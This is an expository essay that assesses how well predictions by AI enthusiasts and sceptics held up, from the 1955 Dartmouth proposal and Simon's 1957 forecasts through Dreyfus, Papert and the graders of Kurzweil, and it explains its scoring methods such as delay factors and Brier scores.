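# Predictions by AI sceptics and enthusiasts: which ones held up

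## What counts as a checkable claim and how to score it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. The name dates from 1955, when four American researchers used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The British mathematician Alan Turing had already made a forecast of how far such machines would get in 1950.

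Enthusiasts have expected machines to do more, or to do it sooner, than other people thought, while sceptics have expected less, or later. Both now cite past predictions in their support. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) takes back a 2015 article that treated worry about AI as a mistake for a charitable movement, and says he now trusts the people he criticised much more. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviews eight years of his own forecasts and concludes that several were too hopeful, although many sounded gloomy when he made them.

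A checkable claim needs a task, a standard of success and, ideally, a date. Matthews credits the people he met in 2015 with being open to the idea that AI could matter enormously. They may well deserve that credit, but no event could have shown their openness to be wrong. The labels "enthusiast" and "sceptic" apply to claims rather than people, because one person can make both kinds. Brooks, for example, is sceptical about household robots, but in 2018 he expected some large city to close an area to human drivers by the early 2030s.

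### Kinds of prediction

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sort these predictions into four kinds. The most familiar kind gives a date or an outcome, for example that by 2000 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation alone. A scenario is a conditional claim, such as that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. A plan is a claim that a method will work, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. The fourth kind covers claims about problems and limits, including the claim that AI is impossible.

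A dated claim can be checked once its date arrives, whether or not anyone acts on it, but a scenario or plan can be tested only after someone meets its condition. For example, nobody has yet scanned and simulated a whole human brain, so the passage of time isn't evidence for or against a plan that relies on doing so.

Claims about what AI cannot do usually have to be reworked before they can be tested. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas based an argument on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence", which the system cannot prove. Lucas held that people can see that such a sentence is true, but that a machine could not see this about its own sentence. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, this puts no limit on what a machine can do, so it is hard to say what would refute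 it. They extract a weaker prediction from the intuition behind the argument, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI.

Another of their cases is Bruce Edmonds's argument, based on a mathematical result, that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This places almost no limit on AI, because a program could still beat every human being in every situation a human being will ever meet.

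When restating a prediction so it can be checked, it is tempting to stretch an opponent's claim and shrink one's own, which the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer listed among the tricks for winning arguments. Armstrong and colleagues look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim before judging whether it is true, and they accept that the original author may disown that version. Their reading of Lucas seems fair, but it does not count as checkable here because it doesn't specify how much trouble is predicted or by when.

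The word "computer" can also be vague. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many early forecasts, notes that Dreyfus elsewhere narrows this to a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. Those techniques were symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules and symbols for the machine to manipulate, such as the symbols labelled "red", "block" and "pick up" in SHRDLU, a program from around 1971. Most current AI instead uses deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks (webs of simple numerical units with adjustable connections) on large amounts of data. Today's AI assistants run on large language models, which are deep learning systems trained to predict text. When one of them does something that was said to be impossible for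 a computer, it disproves the claim if "computer" meant any computer, but not if it meant only one running a symbolic program.

### "Never", "by" and "no earlier than"

A single machine that does a task refutes the claim that machines will never do it, but nothing can confirm the claim, because such a machine might still come later. The claim that machines will do it one day has the opposite problem, since events can confirm it but not refute it. Brooks sensibly sets a date. He labels some of his forecasts "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050, so even his most sweeping doubts can be checked.

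A prediction that something will happen "by 1970" can be wrong about the event or only about its timing. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. None was, though machines did later beat every human player. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with predictions for the year ahead, finds that its own misses have more to do with timing than with direction. In 2023 it predicted that some group would spend over $1 billion training a single model. It marked this a miss a year later, but spending did eventually reach that level. The report defends the harsh mark by arguing that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

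A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than 2030" is much safer than one that also sets a latest date. In 2018 Brooks wrote that people would not be on Mars, using cargo landed there in advance, before 2032, and that there would be no permanent colony before 2036. At the time this was far more cautious than what the head of SpaceX was predicting. Brooks now thinks he was wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark both forecasts "not wrong" when those years arrive. They will hold even if nobody reaches Mars until 2100. He took a bigger risk with tourist flights to the edge of space, which he expected to run more often than weekly no earlier than 2022 but by 2026. Flights did not become that frequent by 2026, so he was right only about the earliest date.

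A perfect score may mean little if the predictions were cautious. The software engineer Dan Luu graded a number of well-known futurists and other forecasters, and gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu adds that Caplan achieved this mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. A cautious prediction that held up is more impressive if someone serious was predicting the opposite at the time.

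### Verdicts and delay

Each claim gets one of five verdicts, on the evidence available in December 2026.

| Verdict | Claim that machines will do it | Claim that machines will not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Held | It happened by the stated date, or at all if the claim had no date | The stated date arrived first |
| Came true late | It happened after the stated date | Does not arise |
| Failed | The date has passed and it has still not happened | It happened within the period the claim covered |
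| Still open | The date lies ahead, or there is no date and it has not happened | The date lies ahead, or the claim is "never" and nothing has refuted it |
| Not checkable | No definite task or no standard of success | The same |

The scheme treats the two sides unevenly. An enthusiast who gets the date wrong can still be scored "came true late", a verdict no sceptic can get, while a sceptic who says "never" can do no better than "still open". A verdict of "failed" on an enthusiast's dated claim is also provisional, since the event may still happen. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that machines had completed none of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal. Large language models have since made that judgement out of date for at least one of those tasks, using language.

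The delay factor measures how late a prediction was. It is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, so if someone predicts an event in ten years and it takes forty, the factor is 4. An event that arrives on time gives a factor of 1, and an early one gives less than 1. If the event has not happened yet, the wait so far gives only a minimum for the factor. This measure penalises short forecasts more heavily than long ones. If an event arrives five years late, the factor is 6 for someone who predicted one year and 1.25 for someone who predicted twenty.

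*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives numerical forecasts of AI progress from 2025 through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that progress on its quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. If that ratio held, each milestone would take about one and a half times as long to reach as forecast.

Claims about what a machine can do (capability claims) need separate verdicts from claims about how widely people will use it or whom it will replace (adoption claims). Simon made both kinds in one passage of 1960, though readers usually remember only one. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but also that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser takes this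 context as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting human-level AI at all. That reading may be too generous, because comparative advantage concerns who does a job most economically, and people can have it even beside machines able to do every job. The context softens Simon's forecast about employment but barely changes his forecast about capability.

Adoption is also slower. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use. These are one experienced engineer's rules of thumb, and he relies on examples such as the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, but Microsoft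 did not embrace its free descendant, Linux, until 2012. Still, the estimates explain how someone can correctly predict that a machine will work but be badly wrong about when it will matter.

### Probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 40%. If it happens, the first person scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and the second scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36. If it does not, the first scores 0.0025 and the second scores 0.16.

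So the person at 5% scores slightly better than the person at 40% if the event doesn't happen, and much worse if it does. One event can't show who forecasts better, since things with a 5% chance do happen one time in twenty. Ten such events give better evidence. If two of the ten happen, the person who always said 5% does better, averaging 0.1825 against 0.20 for the person who always said 40%. If three happen, the person who said 40% does better, with 0.22 against 0.2725. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes a convenient baseline. Forecasting tournaments rank their entrants by scores like these, and people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments are called "superforecasters".

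For most of the history of AI, there are no forecasts the formula can score. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found that long-range forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence, often word their forecasts too vaguely to be judged, and usually leave no baseline for comparison.

### What distorts the record

People remember a famous expert's spectacular error and forget the cautious forecast that came out about right. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when machines would reach adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within twenty years and 42% said more than fifty. These answers don't fit the picture of a whole profession expecting success within the decade.

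People who collect predictions also introduce bias. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor over whether any machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early database of AI predictions recorded Kurzweil's yes as a forecast but omitted Kapor's no. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to write books about it. The project compared public statements with surveys and estimates very roughly that such effects make the median published date less than a decade earlier. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests a larger bias, of roughly decades, because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it.

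Quotations also get sharper as people repeat them, and some may never have been accurate. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Turing "Ronald". A fair grader would leave that quotation out and use what Minsky wrote in 1967, that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

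Minsky's own later account can't safely be relied on either. He recalled thinking around 1970 that the job might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people unconsciously edit their memories until they seem to have been right, so only the wording used at the time should count. Hindsight affects graders too. Muehlhauser was impressed by Dreyfus's report when he read it decades later, but admits he will never know what he would have thought of it without knowing what happened in the next fifty years.

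Scores also vary with the grader. Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy range from his own 86% to Luu's 7%. The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts and scores 48% on the 69 it has graded, or 57% if near misses earn half a point. It leaves the original wording unchanged, publishes a reason for every mark and advises readers to be suspicious of the half points. Brooks, who also grades himself, has loosened his definition of a driverless taxi to include cars that remote staff can help, which makes his forecast easier to refute. He has also said that he wants credit when something arrives in a different form from the one people promised. Few of these graders are outsiders to the dispute. Brooks founds robot companies, and Muehlhauser and Matthews have both worked for Open Philanthropy, which has studied the risks of advanced AI.

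### Styles of reasoning

A verdict on a prediction is more useful if the reader also knows how the forecaster reached it. In an impossibility argument, such as Lucas's, the forecaster reasons from the nature of minds or computers to a limit that no program of a given kind can pass. In an argument from present failure, the forecaster expects future systems to make the same mistakes as today's. In trend extrapolation, the forecaster extends a measured series, such as computing power or test scores, into the future.

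A forecaster taking the outside view sets aside the details of a case and looks at how similar cases turned out. The prediction depends heavily on which cases the forecaster considers similar. Armstrong and colleagues find this method on both sides of the early dispute over AI. The Dartmouth organisers had a long record of solving hard problems with simple models, and they saw AI as another such problem. Dreyfus looked at AI projects themselves and saw a repeated pattern of early success, grand claims and then disappointment.

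Sections 4 to 8 cover the disputed abilities one at a time, and each ends with a small table that lists each claim's date, verdict, delay factor and style of reasoning.

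## The enthusiasts' case and their record on dates

The enthusiasts' original argument is that people can describe thinking as a process, and that a computer can carry out any process described in enough detail. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon opened their 1955 Dartmouth proposal with this argument. They conjectured that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. They wanted ten people to spend two months of the following summer trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals that summer.

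The forecast can't be checked because "significant" sets no standard. In 2006, McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. Armstrong and colleagues partly defend the organisers' optimism, because computers in 1955 already did mathematics that only highly skilled people had managed before, and nobody had good reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. But the organisers took for granted that the brain wastes most of its processing, since they expected intelligence from a machine with as little memory as Rochester's IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits (about nine kilobytes).

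The second step of the argument has held up better than the first. Nobody has yet described how people understand a sentence in enough detail to program it directly. Deep learning avoids this problem. Engineers only have to describe how a network should adjust its connections, and the network acquires the ability from examples.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

By 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had working programs. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed a banquet speech that Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957 to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan how organisations run. Simon and Newell called a problem well structured if it could be stated in numbers and solved by a known, practical method. Most executive decisions are ill structured. A sick-leave policy is written in words, for example, and nobody has a formula for the quality of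 a school system. They held that computers could now tackle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one.

The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints the evidence they gave. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other computers designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers or played rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music using Palestrina's counterpoint, and someone Simon considered a competent judge found the result aesthetically interesting. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few, but he predicted that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

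Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 magazine article that names this leap the "first-step fallacy". People commit it when they see a simple program work and conclude that more of the same will lead to a useful, intelligent machine. The next step often fails because of the combinatorial explosion. With 30 options at each stage, looking four stages ahead means considering 810,000 sequences and looking eight ahead means 656 billion, so a heuristic that works on the small version of a problem may be useless on the large one.

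Simon gave his four predictions ten years to come true.

| Prediction for 1967 | Verdict | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Came true late (1997) | 4 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Came true late (2026 at the latest) | At most 6.9 |
| A computer will write music that critics credit with considerable aesthetic value | Not checkable | None |
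| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Failed | At least 6.9 |

The chess verdict is slightly generous because IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match but did not take his title. The date for the theorem depends on which result counts as important, so the table gives only the longest possible delay. Section 7 discusses which results might count.

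The music prediction makes critics the judges but is unclear about how many must agree. One listener had already praised the ILLIAC's music before Simon spoke, while critics might never reach a consensus. Psychology researchers write computer models of the mind, but they still state most of their theories in words or as statistical relationships.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarise his complaint as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answer the three charges in turn. Simon still defended the predictions in 1998, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange with the computer scientist William Rapaport (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He added that, in the equivalent position, he would make them again for the same reasons.

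This defence fails on dates. When Simon wrote that email, only the chess prediction had clearly come true, and it was thirty years late. He has a better case on the direction of progress, because machines have now done two of the four things he predicted. His remark about the equivalent position is harder to dismiss, since it amounts to saying that the forecast was reasonable given what was known in 1957. Comparing the forecast with what other well-informed people expected at about the same time would test that claim.

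### How many researchers expected quick success

Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he was more cautious. At a panel discussion that year, he granted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain if someone first described the brain exactly, which nobody could do. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of modern neural networks, although they run as software on digital chips. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

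John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was more sceptical. At the same panel, McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was static. Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the day, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce replied that these were nice bets, and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

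Shannon, who knew the field well, expected much slower progress, so Simon's forecast was not the only reasonable one at the time. Pierce said he was no expert on computers and did not know what would happen, but McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade him. Muehlhauser concludes that some of the earliest AI researchers, but not all, thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Most early publications give no date. The doubters may have been in the majority but had less reason to write about the subject.

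Some of those who did name dates soon had to move them. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 people would have built a machine able to set off an "explosive development in science". In 1970 he moved the date back sixteen years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in 1994, give or take ten years.

The forecast of "three to eight years" that *Life* attributed to Minsky in 1970 is not assessed here because the quotation is disputed. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky did say in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, but the word "may" makes that claim impossible to refute.

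### Waiting for the hardware

Most researchers had become wary of early dates by the mid-1970s. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter". A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from the years 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz.

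Both men estimated how much computing the brain does, measured how fast computers were improving, and worked out when computers would catch up. If the speed available at a given price doubles every two years, the wait is two years multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. Someone who underestimates the brain's computing a thousandfold therefore misses ten doublings and predicts a date twenty years too early. Twenty years is a large error in a date, though a small one given how little anyone knew about the brain.

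This approach fixed the weakest part of the 1955 case because it no longer depended on existing machines being nearly powerful enough. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which Minsky had thought might just be powerful enough.

However, the calculation gives a date only for the hardware, and AI may need more than hardware. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", progress that comes from hard work and money, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had yet. Grind is fairly predictable. For example, thousands of engineers have improved computer chips at a steady rate for decades. Insight is hard to predict, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody in 2012 could have said when to expect a proof. A forecaster who reasons from hardware to AI has to show that no such idea is missing,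 and Armstrong and Sotala found that many skip this step.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had worked on machines that recognise speech and text, extended the hardware argument to every information technology. Under his "law of accelerating returns", they all improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil predicted a "singularity", a radical break in human history, in about 2045. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he based this date on his expectation that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ computations a second by the early 2030s, and on a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

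Kurzweil also applies his law to the evolution of life, but Armstrong and colleagues could find no evolutionary biologist who agrees with him. They take the law much more seriously as a description of computing, and one of his forecasts supports it there. In 1999 he estimated the human brain's capacity at 20 quadrillion calculations a second and predicted that the top supercomputer would reach that speed by 2009. IBM scheduled such a machine for 2012, a delay factor of about 1.3 (13 years instead of 10). That is very good for a ten-year forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware.

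### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala also analysed 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance. Seven of the dates fell after 2100. Among the rest, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the dates scatter around their average, was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else.

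Over a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after making their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala count 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%) in the range of 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed follow much the same pattern. The data don't support the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. In the 55 cases where Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

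Research on expert judgement gives reason to expect poor results. People tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody forecasting human-level AI had an earlier case to learn from.

This is good evidence that a date from a single forecaster, expert or not, deserves little trust. It is weaker evidence that experts know nothing, since two groups can give similar dates and still differ in accuracy, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge. Forecasters often say "about twenty years", but that doesn't make every such forecast wrong. Forecasts of 15 to 25 years made between 2010 and 2012 refer to dates from 2025 to 2037, and most of that period is still ahead.

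The collection is also lopsided. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual people's forecasts from a later version and found that 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s. Another 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and only five came from the earliest AI scientists. The people who assembled the collection had ties to the same futurist circles, and a search among machine learning researchers might have turned up quite different dates.

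### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record is easier to test, because he published long lists of forecasts for particular years. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he described life in 2009, 2019 and later. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counts 147 predictions for 2009 and marks 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86%.

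Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within the next year or couple of years. He argues that critics had thought him wrong by decades or centuries, so an error of a few years still vindicates his view of the future. He still quoted the 86% figure to Fortune in 2017, though he named driverless cars by 2009 as a miss. He also had a commercial reason to want a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his ventures depended on the credibility of his forecasts, and that one of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

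In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine outside volunteers to grade them, each in a different random order. One volunteer graded every statement. Across 531 assessments, the volunteers rated the statement true in 27%, weakly true in 15%, weakly false in 14% and false in 32%, and could not classify it in 11%. The combined share for true and weakly true was 42%, compared with only 30% in a second group of volunteers, who did not work in random order.

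In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. This time about half of the assessments were plain "false". The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, rating them all false. These were about lifelike virtual contact between people, such as three-dimensional phone calls. Luu's 7%, by contrast, comes from 59 forecasts for a range of years.

| Grader | Forecasts graded | What counted as a hit | Score |
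|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or likely to be within a couple of years | 86% |
| Kurzweil | The same 147 | Entirely correct by the end of 2009 | 78% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Nine volunteers | The same 172 | True by 2011 | 27% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| 34 volunteers | The same 105 | True | 12% |
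| Luu | 59 for various years | Every part true | 7% |

Differences in the scoring rules explain only part of the gap between 42% and 86%. Leniency about dates doesn't explain it, because the volunteers also allowed Kurzweil two extra years. Leaving out the assessments they could not classify would raise their figure to 48%. Also counting every "weakly false" as a hit, which would be hard to defend, would raise it to 64%.

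The score also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers listed this as two statements, which gives one miss and one easy hit. But their list has only 25 more items than Kurzweil's, and even if all 25 were misses, his 127 hits would still be 74% of the 172 items.

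Much of the rest comes from how generously Kurzweil reads his own words. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct, citing music players that people clip to their blouses and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marks this essentially correct, getting "close to a dozen" by counting the printer on a person's desk and the several processors inside a single device.

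The gap between the volunteers' scores and Luu's has more to do with how they scored forecasts and which ones they included. If only forecasts rated simply "true" count as correct, the volunteers' score drops from 42% to 27% for the 2009 forecasts and is 12% for the 2019 ones. Luu's list includes many of the 2019 forecasts, and Luu marks a forecast wrong if any part of it is false.

Under that rule, Luu marks one of Kurzweil's best forecasts about AI wrong. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2019 massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a kind of simulated natural selection, would be in wide use. Neural networks were in wide use by then, but genetic algorithms were not. This half-right forecast is much better evidence of foresight about AI than the prediction for 2019 that Armstrong's volunteers rated most accurate, which was that the human underclass would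 still be an issue.

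## The sceptics' case and their record on limits

By the end of 1965, eight of Simon's ten years had passed and none of his four predictions looked close to coming true. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the predictions were wrong about more than timing. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Dreyfus (1965) argued that researchers had solved the easy parts of several problems and wrongly assumed that the hard parts were more of the same. He wrote that, by their definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon.

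In one area after another, he found that an impressive early result was followed by large claims and then by unexpected difficulty. In 1957 a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. They followed it with a more general program that solved puzzles, but by the end of 1962 Newell had admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs were unsolved. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not. Researchers in machine translation had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954. Over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on the field and learned mainly that grammar and meaning were more complicated than anyone had suspected.

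Pattern recognition, such as reading print, is an exception. Dreyfus admits that it had no easy early success, though researchers missed plenty of deadlines. In 1957 one researcher expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance within about two years. By 1959 the best estimates had risen to five years, and in 1963 an expert still saw no versatile print reader coming.

Dreyfus tried to explain what was holding the programs back, because missed deadlines alone don't prove that there is a limit. The researchers may just have needed more time.

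### Three human abilities

Dreyfus starts from a chess player who was thinking aloud for Newell and Simon. The player says he notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus argues that he can't have found the rook by checking every piece and every possible defender, because people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move. He thinks cues from all over the board, which the player never attends to directly, make one part of it look weak or promising. He calls this fringe consciousness. A program had no such awareness and could only check the possibilities one by one.

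People can also tell the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its way through logic problems by first ignoring minor details. It had twelve operations for changing a formula but planned with only the eight "essential" ones. The programmers had sorted the operations before the program ran, so in Dreyfus's view they had already supplied the insight. A program that had to do the sorting would need another program to decide what mattered, which would need another, and so on without end.

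The third ability is tolerating ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. People make the meaning only as exact as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to settle the exact meaning of every word. Since each word's meaning depends partly on the others, it would go round in a circle.

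All three abilities help people cope with a world in which almost anything might be relevant. Dreyfus gives the example of betting on a horse. A bettor can usually go by the horse's age, jockey and past form, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

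He used these abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected from digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
| Everyday activity without exact rules | Translating natural language, guessing riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Failure |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Success |
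| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, mathematics with no mechanical test for what is provable | Very limited success |

Programs could succeed at simple association and simple formal systems because those tasks need none of the three abilities. He concluded that significant progress on the rest would require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Until then, he thought people should work alongside digital computers, deciding what mattered and leaving the calculation to the machine. The comparison with alchemy in his title allows for eventual success, since people did turn lead into gold, but only after they gave up alchemy and learned to work on the atomic nucleus.

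This is a much better argument than the common complaint that computers only do what programmers tell them. It identifies particular abilities, explains why programs of the time lacked them, and uses the same explanation for the successes and failures.

### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert criticised Dreyfus's argument by separating three claims: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. He thought the first was true but useless. Neither computers nor people can draw a round square, for example, and a limit matters to researchers only if someone can say where it is.

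Papert argued that Dreyfus's betting example compares the computer with an imaginary person who never misses a decisive fact, and he called this the "superhuman human" fallacy. A computer that ignores some facts will sometimes miss a decisive one, but so will every human gambler. The objection is good because Dreyfus needed to show that computers would do worse than people, and he showed only that they would make mistakes.

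Papert also complained that Dreyfus took one failed method as proof that a problem had no solution. Dreyfus thought a computer would take far too long to search an enormous list because he imagined it reading every entry in turn. Programmers already had shortcuts similar to using alphabetical order to find a name in a telephone directory, as well as cleverer ones.

Dreyfus also did not consider the size of the computer. Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the "puny machines" of the first decade had failed. This is Papert's best point, because computers did improve by factors of that size and today's systems could not run otherwise.

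Papert answered Dreyfus's charge of stagnation by saying that Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from a 1963 anthology of the earliest work. He compared AI with aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later engineers studied metals or equations, so an onlooker who counted only new aeroplanes might have thought they were making no progress. He added that customers could by then buy several dozen kinds of machine for reading print, and that the remaining difficulty was making them cheaper than human typists.

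However, Papert was no better than Dreyfus at seeing which methods would work. He thought intelligence came from knowledge and definable operations on it, and he rightly inferred that an intelligent system would have to be very large. But he dismissed as "romantic" those researchers who hoped intelligence would emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organising or unintelligible. Deep learning fits that description fairly well. A modern neural network starts with random connection strengths, and its engineers can explain only part of how it works even after it has been trained.

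### Stalled methods and impossible tasks

Sceptics of AI often conflate three claims: that existing methods will stop making progress, that no digital computer can do the task whatever its program, and that a computer that did the task would still not understand it. Dreyfus made the first two in 1965 without clearly separating them.

The claim that symbolic AI would stall has no date, so the best verdict it can get under the rules in section 1 is "still open". It has held up so far for language and perception. In sixty years of attempts, nobody wrote rules that let a computer translate or recognise faces as well as a person can, and the researchers who eventually succeeded used other methods. The claim failed for chess, because Deep Blue won in 1997 largely through very fast search.

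Dreyfus was wrong that digital computers could not do these tasks. He gave translating, solving riddles and recognising distorted patterns as examples of what would require a different kind of machine, and systems running on digital chips now handle all three.

Armstrong and colleagues reached a similarly mixed judgement in 2014. They found that Dreyfus, who had no special knowledge of AI, had described its difficulties better than the experts had, and often for the right reasons. But he pushed his conclusions too far, as when he wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near". He later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues dismissed this because his 1965 text strongly suggests a limit.

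They don't blame the researchers of 1965 for doubting him. He was an outsider contradicting people who knew the field, and most outsiders who do that are wrong. But the researchers could have allowed that he might be right and watched whether the cycle of success, excitement and difficulty continued. That seems fair, and it would have taken them little effort.

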